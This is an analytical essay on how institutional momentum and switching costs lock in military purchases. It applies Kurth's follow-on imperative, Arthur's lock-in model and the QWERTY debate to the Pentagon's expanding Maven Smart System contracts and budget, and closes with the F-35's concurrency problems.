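# How institutional momentum locks in military AI purchases, and what has reversed such choices

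## How armed forces buy systems, and when a choice is locked in

Military procurement is how defence ministries and armed services acquire weapons, vehicles, software and the support that keeps them working. When they make a large purchase, firms build factories for it, officers plan operations around it, schools train crews to use it, and legislators learn how many jobs it brings to their districts. These commitments create institutional momentum, the tendency of a programme to continue because organizations have come to depend on it, whatever its current merit. Scholars developed the idea by studying power grids, bombers and missiles. Whether it also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which several governments are now buying in a hurry, depends partly on how armed forces buy things and partly on what counts as evidence that they can no longer back out.

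### The purchasing cycle

Countries buy in different ways, but *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes six phases that recur. In the first, a service identifies something it would have to do in a war but cannot do now, such as moving tanks across an ocean. National strategy and the budget limit this step, since a government that has ruled out distant wars is unlikely to ask for heavy transport aircraft. In the second phase, staff turn the need into technical requirements, such as payload, range and runway length, that are specific enough to test and write into a contract. In the third, officials survey possible suppliers and invite bids. In the fourth, they evaluate the bids, negotiate and pick a winner.

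The fifth phase, managing the contract and the deliveries, covers development, trials, acceptance and training the first crews, which is most of what outsiders think of as "the programme". The trials include an operational test, in which ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions. The last phase is review, which for a system in service has to cover years of upkeep, spare parts and upgrades.

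Cancelling a purchase does more harm the later it happens. Dropping an idea in the first phase wastes some staff time. Once a contract exists, the buyer may owe the supplier compensation. Once the old equipment is scrapped, a buyer that cancels has to do without until a replacement arrives, which can take many years. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the US Air Force received its first aircraft in 2011.

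### What changes with software and AI

A sequence of this kind assumes that the requirement stays the same while the supplier works, which is rarely true for software. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two US defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee that product timelines in AI run to weeks or months. Both firms stand to gain from faster buying, but the complaint about fixed sequences predates them. In the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" method of repeated small rounds because building complex programs stage by stage worked badly.

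Governments have created faster ways to buy military systems. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issues open calls that lead to prototype agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulations, the standard rulebook for government purchases. The Replicator initiative of August 2023 used this process and aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for an equipment programme and three for a digital one. By default, programmes field a minimum version early and improve it in use. Ukraine has gone further by letting units buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 items, from drones to surveillance software.

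The buyer also receives something different under what Goussac and Boulanin call "AI as a service". The supplier provides a capability and a stream of updates, usually through a cloud platform, and the buyer pays for access, where once it would have owned a finished product. An air force that owns a transport aircraft can keep flying it after the maker has closed, for as long as the spares last, but a force that licenses a model may lose the use of it entirely when the licence ends.

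Machine-learning systems are also harder to test than conventional hardware. Conventional hardware gives the same output for the same input, so a test result stays informative for years. Machine-learning systems are opaque, trials only partly reveal how they fail, and the supplier may replace the tested version within months. The phases of acquisition therefore overlap and repeat. Specialists use the term "concurrency" for producing or fielding a system before its development and testing are finished. Managers of aircraft programmes choose to take this risk, but for AI it is close to the norm.

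This could make lock-in more or less likely. Short contracts keep the first sums small and give the buyer frequent chances to stop. But a linear process has fixed gateways where somebody must decide whether to continue, while a rolling process may never reach such a decision unless the buyer schedules one. Goussac and Boulanin are optimistic about iterative buying, but they set a similar condition, that it clarifies who is responsible only if governments build accountability into each decision point.

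### The parts of an AI purchase

Armed forces seldom buy AI as a separate item. It may come inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves many systems. A single weapon can contain several AI components, such as one for navigation and another for forecasting repairs. A component built into a fighter jet is as hard to drop as the jet itself, however well or badly the component works.

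When armed forces buy AI as standalone software, the purchase can be divided into several parts. The model layer is the trained AI itself. The platform layer is the software that connects a model to data, users and workflows. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that US forces use to combine intelligence data, select targets and plan strikes, belongs mainly to the platform layer. The other parts are the data, the computing equipment, and the routines of the people who use the system.

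Some of these parts are harder to replace than others. If the platform has an open interface, meaning a published technical connection that lets another supplier's component fit, the buyer can in principle swap one model for another and repeat the tests. Replacing the platform is harder, because every data source and every user has to be reconnected. With data, much depends on the contract. A ministry may own its raw imagery but lack data rights (the legal right to use, modify and share) over the labels and formats that a supplier has added. Computing ties the buyer down to the extent that secret work can run only on machines that security officials have approved. Workflows are the least visible part because no contract lists them, but headquarters staff who have learnt to pass a target from desk to desk in a certain order have to unlearn it. A defence ministry could change models every year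 and remain tied to the same platform for twenty, so a claim that an army is "locked in to AI" is of little use unless it specifies which part.

### From Eisenhower to technological momentum

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning about the politics of arms buying in a televised address on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. He said that the combination of an immense military establishment and a large permanent arms industry was new to the country, and that people felt its influence "in every city, every statehouse". The book chapter *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* reproduces this passage. He also urged the country to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", according to the transcript that DocsTeach publishes as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*. By including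 "unsought", Eisenhower allowed that such influence could grow without anyone plotting to acquire it.

The phrase he coined has misled people, because it suggests a single body with a single aim. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, better describes American weapons buying as following a shifting balance among the firms that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them. Each of them can be a constituency, meaning a group that gains from a programme and can defend it. Constituencies often disagree. A service may want to retire an aircraft that a legislator wants to keep in production, and the programme's fate then depends on who prevails.

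Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, studied electricity systems. He described a technology as a system that includes turbines and power lines as well as utilities, banks, regulators, university departments and public opinion. As such a system grows, it gains what he called technological momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his description of a mass of machines and organizations with "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity" and treats momentum as closely related to path dependence and lock-in. Hughes thought it took something on the scale of a war to change a system's course.

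His work also illustrates path dependence, in which today's outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present merits. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply. London, as Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British engineers were as capable as American ones, but laws passed from 1882 onwards kept supply within the boundaries of parishes and other old local authorities. The electrical equipment a Londoner could use therefore depended on boundaries that dated back to medieval churches.

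Momentum does not last forever, however. Sovacool and his colleagues add later stages to Hughes's scheme, in which mature systems are reconfigured, those who control them face challenges, and some systems decline. Their cases include American electric streetcars and British coal. The large disruptions Hughes describes can end momentum, and so can regulation and rival technologies.

For weapons, the most specific mechanism is the "follow-on imperative", a term the political scientist James Kurth put in the subtitle of his 1972 article *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*. He explained it at length in testimony to Congress on 30 September 1977, printed in full in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). Kurth proposed that when one of the nine big American aerospace production lines is about to fall idle, it receives a new contract, usually for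 something structurally similar to what it was already making. In 1968, for example, Lockheed's plant in Georgia finished building the C-141 transport and went straight on to the larger C-5A. The official account, by contrast, is that a service finds that it needs a weapon, invites bids and takes the most cost-effective design.

The reason for the rule was that only a few production lines could build each type of aircraft, from three for large bombers to six for fighters, and the Defense Department thought it reckless to lose any of them. Managers, shareholders, bankers and workers agreed. The pressure favoured successors that resembled the old product, because they disrupted the plant least. Kurth charted the contracts from 1960 to 1977 and judged that the rule could perhaps explain 15 of the 17.

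### Telling lock-in from merit

Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, asked what proof there was that this was anything more than the best contractor getting the business. Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official testifying alongside Kurth, thought the pattern had a more innocent explanation. In his view, a firm short of work puts its best engineers on the next bid and cuts its price as far as it can, while a firm busy with its last contract can do neither, so the firm that needs work wins on the merits of its offer.

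Kurth replied with three cases in which the government's own technical evaluators had preferred another company. The selection boards had chosen Boeing for the F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5A, and Martin for the Apollo spacecraft. Higher officials overruled them and gave the contracts to General Dynamics, Lockheed and North American respectively, and all three awards fitted his pattern. He conceded that some winners really were hungry, and that a fair-minded analyst could justify the Trident missile on defence grounds alone, even though it fitted the pattern perfectly.

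Kurth's count of 15 is less solid than it looks. It includes the F-111 as successor to the B-58 bomber, a pairing he called less certain. It also includes Minuteman III and Poseidon, the first American missiles to carry several independently targetable warheads. But in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) found that his economic explanation did not easily fit the decision to build such missiles. He thought strategic and bureaucratic motives were more plausible, and concluded that no single theory would do. A contract can therefore match the pattern but have a different cause.

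Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a choice in place even though a better option exists. Switching costs are everything an organization must pay, redo or go without to replace one system with another. Showing lock-in requires evidence that a system outlived the reasons for buying it, or that somebody refused a better option because of switching costs. A programme's survival is not enough evidence, since it may last because it works or because nobody has built anything better. Survival despite serious problems is not enough either. Major weapons tend to arrive late, over budget and short of their requirements, as Smith (2022) notes in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, so it is common for a troubled programme to continue.

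By this standard, the follow-on pattern alone proves little. The overruled boards' choices are better evidence because they show what informed judges thought superior at the time. But Kurth explained the reversal only for the C-5A, saying that Lockheed needed the contract. Keeping a supplier in business is a motive related to switching cost, but not quite the same. Gansler came closer to describing switching cost when he told the committee that Congress had kept some production lines open for years, at relatively high cost, when the Defense Department had not asked for the output. He did not name the lines.

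Path dependence is a weaker finding than lock-in, and it can be sensible. Gansler described a recent competition for some 300 helicopters. The maker Vertol badly needed the work, and a rival already had a production line for more than 1,000 similar machines. The Pentagon chose the rival, because adding to an existing line should cost less than opening another. An earlier decision shaped the later one, and the taxpayer probably gained. Even under true lock-in, keeping the existing system is right if switching to a slightly better one would cost more than the improvement is worth. Any mistake then lies in the original contract.

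Defining "better" is harder. When American scientists and engineers designed plutonium reactors during the Second World War, the engineers mostly wanted gas cooling, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and his colleague Eugene Wigner recommended the water that the project finally used. Hughes takes such disputes as evidence that there is seldom one best design. Anyone who claims that a force passed over a better system therefore has to say by whose measure, preferably one that the force itself had adopted before choosing.

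Lock-in is easier to document for AI models. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence began a pilot of its AI Model Arena, which compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. If a ministry ran such a comparison, kept a lower-scoring incumbent and recorded that switching was too expensive, it would have documented its own lock-in. The arena ranks only models, though, and nobody has built an equivalent for platforms or for the habits of a headquarters staff.

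## Why changing course costs more with time

Most of what makes a system hard to leave builds up gradually, including the habits of a headquarters staff. Economists have modelled one way this happens, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. The standard model is Brian Arthur's, set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It describes a market of many small adopters, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to a defence ministry.

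### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time and in random order, as their old equipment wears out. They cannot wait, and they keep whatever they pick. Half would naturally prefer A and half B, but each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people choose it, for example because experience with it leads to better versions.

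Consider an adopter who prefers B. With no other users, A is worth *a* to this person and B is worth *b*, where *b* is larger. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds an amount *s* to its value. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the adopter will go against personal preference and choose A when

a + s·n_A > b + s·n_B

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

New users who prefer B will still choose A once A's lead in users outweighs their preference. If the preference gap is 10 and each existing user adds 0.5 to an option's value, this happens when A leads by more than 20 users. From then on every new user chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

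Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead wanders like the running score in a series of coin tosses. If the threshold is 20 for each side, one technology crosses it after a little over 400 adoptions on average, and each is equally likely to win. If the people who prefer A felt twice as strongly, B would need a lead of more than 40 before they adopted it, and A's chance of winning would rise to about two in three. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people arrived, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one.

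Reversing the outcome gets more expensive as the lead grows. When A is 30 users ahead, a subsidy of just over 5 is enough to win back a user who naturally prefers B, but at a lead of 60 it takes more than 20. Arthur concluded that a government trying to keep two such options in use has little room for error, since a small subsidy to the trailing option does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader. A defence ministry that pays to keep a second supplier in business could run into the same problem.

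The winner may also be the worse technology. In an example from the 1989 article, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first adopter sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after. Yet if they had all chosen B, it would have been worth more to them than A once more than 30 had adopted it. After 100 adoptions, B would be worth 34 and A would be worth 20.

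These results depend on continued gains from experience. Arthur acknowledged that if those gains run out, the two technologies can share the market. He also thought that the most common real case was simpler than his model. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. He gave FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, as an example. This is probably closer to how armed forces get stuck, since they buy for one kind of war and may have to fight another.

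### When one organization should switch

An organization that decides for all its users can ignore the order of arrival. It should replace a system only if

g × T > S(t)

where *g* is the yearly gain from the better system, *T* is the number of years of use over which it would collect that gain, and *S(t)* is the switching cost at the time of the decision. *S(t)* usually grows, because there are more users to retrain, more workflows to rebuild and more security certifications to obtain again. Money already spent on the old system does not belong in it. The skills and routines which that money paid for do matter, though, because they are still useful and the organization would have to build them afresh.

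As a hypothetical example, suppose a force could switch to a better system that would save one central office 100,000 hours a year for four years, or 400,000 hours in total. Every user would need an eight-hour course. With 20,000 users, retraining would take 160,000 hours, so switching would save time overall. By the time the force had 80,000 users, retraining would take 640,000 hours, more than the switch would save, even if neither system had changed. The break-even point is 50,000 users.

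The result changes if the saving goes to the users themselves, at five hours per person each year:

| Users | Retraining cost (hours) | Four-year gain, fixed saving | Four-year gain, saving per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 160,000 | 400,000: switch | 400,000: switch |
| 80,000 | 640,000 | 400,000: keep | 1,600,000: switch |

In the last column, each person gives up eight hours to save twenty, so switching is worthwhile regardless of the number of people. User growth alone therefore does not produce lock-in. Lock-in requires the costs of switching to grow faster than the benefits, either because the benefits do not depend on the number of users or because each user becomes harder to move. For instance, a rising number of Maven users would be weak evidence of lock-in unless we also knew roughly how much a rival system would save each of them.

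*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, describes a US Navy test of whether retraining typists was worth the cost. In 1944 the Navy retrained 14 typists on a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented as a faster alternative to the standard QWERTY layout. After 83 hours their average speed had risen 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. The Navy report implied that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

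Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Navy had measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY group's recorded improvement by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak had run the experiment himself. In the 1950s the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. His ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. He then gave them further training alongside ten matched typists who stayed with QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that the switch would never pay for itself.

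Strong's groups of ten were small, but the design included a comparison that is easy to leave out. A new system comes with training and attention that might also improve the old one. The *g* in the rule should therefore be the new system's advantage over an existing system that has had the same training and attention. A force that compares a newly supported system with a neglected one will overestimate *g*.

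### Why governments find it harder

The replacement rule gives the right answer only if decision-makers count the whole gain. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that in politics they often do not, and that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets.

He argues that politics produces more of the feedback that Arthur described. People put effort into a party, coalition or policy when they expect others to do the same, so whatever is ahead attracts more support. Laws and official policies bind everybody, even those who dislike them, and people build careers and skills around them. Those who gain authority can use it to change the rules in their favour.

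Mistakes are also harder to correct in government than in business. A company that makes a bad product loses customers to a rival, but a government department rarely has a rival. Without prices or profits, it is hard to tell how well a policy is working or which part is at fault. The people who design institutions often make them hard to change on purpose, to limit what their successors can do. Elected politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 did not want to waste political capital on a pension shortfall that would arrive in 2010.

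A smaller *T* in the rule represents a shorter horizon. In the example with 20,000 users, switching takes 160,000 hours and saves 400,000. An official who will leave in a year sees all of that work but only 100,000 hours of the savings, and so keeps the old system.

Pierson was writing about institutions and public policies, so applying his argument to weapons and software extends it. He also allowed that competition has some effect in international relations, and defence is the part of government most exposed to it. An army with bad equipment may lose a war. But wars are infrequent, and a ministry can go a long time between them without learning that a rival's system is better.

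The British academic David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of the rule, *S(t)* is already large by the time a ministry knows *g*. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are cheap to correct, because some will turn out to be mistakes.

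The value of being able to switch systems later can be estimated. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a force expects to have 80,000 users and can buy either a rigid design or a flexible one. Replacing the rigid design later would take 640,000 hours. Replacing the flexible one would take 240,000, because it uses standard connections and its training carries over to other products. There is an even chance that a better system will appear, with benefits worth 400,000 hours. The force would never switch from the rigid design, because replacing it would take more hours than the better system is worth. With the flexible design, it would gain 160,000 hours if the better system appeared, for an average gain of 80,000. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 80,000 extra hours now to get the flexible design. If the chance of a better system were one in ten, that limit would fall to 16,000.

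Waiting also keeps the option open, but a force that waits goes without the system in the meantime and learns less, because many of a system's effects appear only in use. A small deployment may be the best compromise, provided it stays small until somebody has reviewed the results.

### The case that harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices influence later ones but argue that this is usually harmless. Sometimes the path taken was as good as any other. Sometimes it turned out badly but nobody could have known at the time, and they do not count this as inefficient. They see a failure only when people passed up a better choice that was known, or could have been, and was worth its full cost.

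They think such cases are rare because somebody could profit from fixing them. In Arthur's example, B ends up worth far more than A, so a company that owned B could give early users a discount, win the market and recover the money later. Users who could foresee B's later value would choose it even without a discount. Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that adopters look only at the present.

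Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known examples of lock-in. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975 and had the American market practically to itself for almost two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with longer recording times, which customers wanted, and outsold Betamax within months despite Sony's large early lead. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is inferior. Arthur had cited both QWERTY and Britain's undersized railway freight wagons as examples. According to Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence* (1998), later research found that the small coal wagons suited British conditions well.

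Paul David, the economic historian who had made the QWERTY story famous, replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that his critics had defined harmful lock-in so narrowly that it was bound to be rare. Rational people would hardly stay put for long if a move would leave everyone better off even after paying all its costs. He and Arthur meant something broader: any state, good or bad, that a system leaves only after an outside shock.

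David's more important point is that the money spent fixing a bad choice is itself a loss, which a better early decision might have avoided. People usually patch the choice, work around it or eventually pay to replace it. His example is the old computer code that threatened to fail at the start of the year 2000. Repairing it was sensible by then, but programmers might have avoided the problem with trivial effort when they first wrote the code.

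The critics seem right about keyboards and video recorders, but David's argument still holds without his favourite example. A ministry that follows the replacement rule may be right to keep a system today, but the rule doesn't settle whether the ministry should have let *S(t)* get so high.

The objection is also weaker outside markets, as Pierson argued, because no investor can buy a better public institution cheaply and sell it at a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis partly concede this, writing that poor arrangements might last a long time where a state or military controls the proceeds of production, although they were discussing despots rather than procurement offices.

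### A single buyer that can give orders

Arthur's adopters are stuck partly because none of them can make the others switch, but a defence ministry can order all its units to switch on the same day. Pierson notes that the British government introduced the metric system this way, which a market might never have managed. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argue that a company with enough typists could have changed keyboards on its own if the gain had been real. Coordination should therefore be a minor problem within one ministry, unless the services control their own budgets and choose separately. The problem fits alliances better, because each government decides for itself and has a reason to buy what its partners already use so that they can share data.

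Two other assumptions in Arthur's model fit defence purchases badly. The technologies in the model have no owners, whereas defence suppliers own theirs and can offer early users a low price to build a lead. The owner of a better rival can also offer a low price, but only if the ministry is willing to hold another competition. Arthur's adopters also have to choose as soon as their old equipment wears out, whereas a ministry in peacetime can wait or run a trial, though in a war it may not have the time.

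In government too, a system becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the cost of replacing it rises. Pierson considered the metric system a modest example because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together. He was much less sure that governments could or would force a change when those costs were high. A government can order people to stop using a system by a set date, but they still have to learn the next one. Strong's results suggest that if the government had ordered all its typists to switch to the Dvorak keyboard, each would have needed more than 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed.

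## How a trial becomes a permanent budget line

The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System permanent through a series of small decisions over nine years, in an order common in defence spending. An office pays for a trial and, if users like the result, signs a follow-on contract. As more units ask for access, officials raise the contract's ceiling, the most they may spend under it. They then give the system a place in the multi-year budget, and other offices write plans that assume it will be there.

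A trial ends when its money runs out unless someone makes the case for continuing it. Once a system has a line in the five-year plan, officials have already provisionally planned next year's funding, so anyone who wants to stop it has to make the case, usually against the wishes of the people who use it.

### From drone video to a production contract

Project Maven began in 2017 to address a narrow problem. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The project's software was meant to pick out vehicles and people so that analysts knew where to look. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir replaced it soon after.

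The Maven Smart System came out of that project but does much more. By 2024, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into the system's shared map.

In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility for Project Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the Maven Smart System licences. Congress delayed the handover by passing a stopgap law that kept spending level instead of a full budget. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a senior official described this law as the only thing holding up the move. The NGA's share became a programme of record (an approved programme with its own line in the multi-year budget) in 2023. Three years later the Pentagon moved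 responsibility again, taking duties away from the agency. Programme-of-record status had not protected the agency's role, but Palantir remained the supplier throughout.

In May 2024 the Army signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. Until then, a limited number of operators had been trying out a prototype. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the contract extended access to thousands of people on the Joint Staff and at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. The first order, for $153 million, was to expand a base of only hundreds of licences, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*.

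Under this type of contract, the government places orders as it needs them, up to a ceiling. Press reports often treat the ceiling as spending, but in May 2024 the government had ordered less than a third of that amount. The ceiling still gives the incumbent an advantage, because officials can order more Maven licences within days or weeks but need a new contract to buy a rival product.

In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Senior officials attributed the increase to "growing demand" (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users that month. Demand did grow, to about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

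The official, James Mazol, linked the latest increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began during that period. But user numbers grew no faster than before. They doubled roughly every six months between May 2025 and January 2026, which matches Palantir's claim about earlier years, and then took about eight months to double again. The figures are rounded, and growth might have slowed more without the war. Mazol did not say how many of the 100,000 users use the system regularly.

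### The Feinberg memo and the 2027 request

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. His four-page memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was to hand over administration and security approval. All Maven contracts were to move to the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials could adjust the timetable if a task threatened to interrupt service to the troops.

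Feinberg's main argument was that the system needed stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that every combatant command was using it by then, and an office that depends on year-to-year money cannot easily plan upkeep or hire engineers. He also wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing and make clear who was responsible for performance. These are good reasons, since an informal system that 50,000 people rely on may be as hard to withdraw as a formal one, and harder to inspect.

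Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added a bureaucratic reason. She told DefenseScoop, in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, that the armed services do not organize training and maintenance for a system until they see that it is a programme of record. She thought the status was a good way to get the services moving, though not strictly necessary. She also doubted that Maven would have grown so fast if it had received the status earlier, and wondered whether the new structure would stifle it.

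Others worried about permanence. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that Palantir's system was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get" within the department. A former senior defence official feared that Palantir would make Maven the platform on which all other command software runs, which "would lock them in for a decade". But the official supported Feinberg's proposals overall, because they would force decisions about priorities and make somebody accountable.

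Burger describes the Pentagon's own procedures accurately, but Congress still votes on the money every year, and the five-year plan is not binding. The plan does make continued funding the starting point for the next budget. Officials budgeted $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026 for Mission Command Applications, the programme that pays for Maven. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, they asked for more than $2 billion, and they plan to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The five-year total would be at least $9.6 billion, more than seven times the 2025 contract ceiling.

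Reports of the 2027 request give different totals because they count different things:

| Amount requested | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $2.3 billion | Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform |
| More than $2 billion | Mission Command Applications: licences, engineering, cloud computing, and payments to other firms that build on Maven |
| More than $1.5 billion | The part of Mission Command Applications that would widen access to Maven |
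| $60 million | Another part of it, for a browser-based command centre that works over weak connections |

The largest figure comes from a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, which lists it as one item in a $58.5 billion request for AI and command systems. The others come from more detailed budget documents. Adding the figures would count the same money more than once, and some of it would go to companies other than Palantir.

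### Whether the transition was completed

By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not confirmed that it met Feinberg's deadline. It had taken some of the steps, including appointing an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, as programme director by early August. But when asked about progress that month, an official said that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), even though Feinberg had already made the choice. One option leaders had raised was a larger office that would merge Maven with other command software.

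The office in charge, the Chief Digital and AI Office, then became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. In late November an anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer ran Maven and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who now ran Maven, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, although clear accountability was one of the memo's stated aims.

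Feinberg could order the new status himself, but only Congress could provide the $1.5 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee had recommended a defence bill almost equal in total to the president's request in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. On 23 November, however, Congress still had to agree on fiscal 2027 appropriations, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*.

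### Plans that already assume Maven

Other offices adopted Maven without waiting for the budget. From 1 October 2026, a new licence let every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, open Maven accounts on any network its members may use. The previous licence had covered selected units on a single secret network. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer, and the Corps had replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Army instructors were building courses around Maven because it was "being fielded so fast", a training official said in the U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

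Stanley said in September that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older computer systems and that his office was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Each replacement leaves one fewer system to fall back on. In August, Feinberg had signed a memo directing $244 million to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, 2026).

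Much of the dependence on Maven developed before it had a secure budget line. Commands adopted the system while it ran on a contract that officials could have let lapse, and Feinberg then cited its importance as a reason to fund it permanently. Cancelling the budget line would not undo that dependence, but it would force the commands to find another way to pay for the system.

None of this is evidence of lock-in by itself. Probasco attributed the growth to people liking Maven, and a system that works well would spread in the same way. So it matters how good the evidence of Maven's performance is.

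### What the performance claims support

Nearly all the claims about Maven concern speed or volume. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. Defence officials credited it with identifying more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley later cited 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

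These numbers do not measure Maven's contribution alone, because the pace of a bombing campaign also depends on how many aircraft and munitions are within reach, how strong the enemy's air defences are, and how many targets planners had chosen before the war. They also do not show how many targets were correctly identified. Stanley runs the office responsible for the system, so he has a reason to present it well.

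A better comparison comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This compares the same task with and without the software, but the Maven group was in an exercise and the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Sensors and communications also improved in the twenty years between them.

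The evidence probably shows that Maven is much faster than the disconnected tools it replaced. To decide whether to keep it, a ministry would need to know how it compares with a rival product that had received similar money, data and training, but there are no published figures on this.

### Concurrency and the F-35

An organization that commits money before it has this kind of evidence takes on the risks of concurrency, as the Pentagon did with the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the plane in 2001 and planned to start production while flight tests were under way. Planners expected computer simulation to catch most design faults, so that the tests would largely confirm what engineers already knew.

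Overlapping testing and production could save years, and the services wanted to replace ageing fighters. It could also avoid the cost of a production line standing idle while tests finished. But the plan depended on the tests finding little wrong.

The first F-35 flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon ordered its first production aircraft in 2007. Late in 2010 a bulkhead in the short take-off version cracked less than a tenth of the way through its planned fatigue test. Engineers redesigned it, and mechanics had to strengthen aircraft already built. In 2011 Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the programme, called the assumption behind overlapping testing and production a "miscalculation". In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

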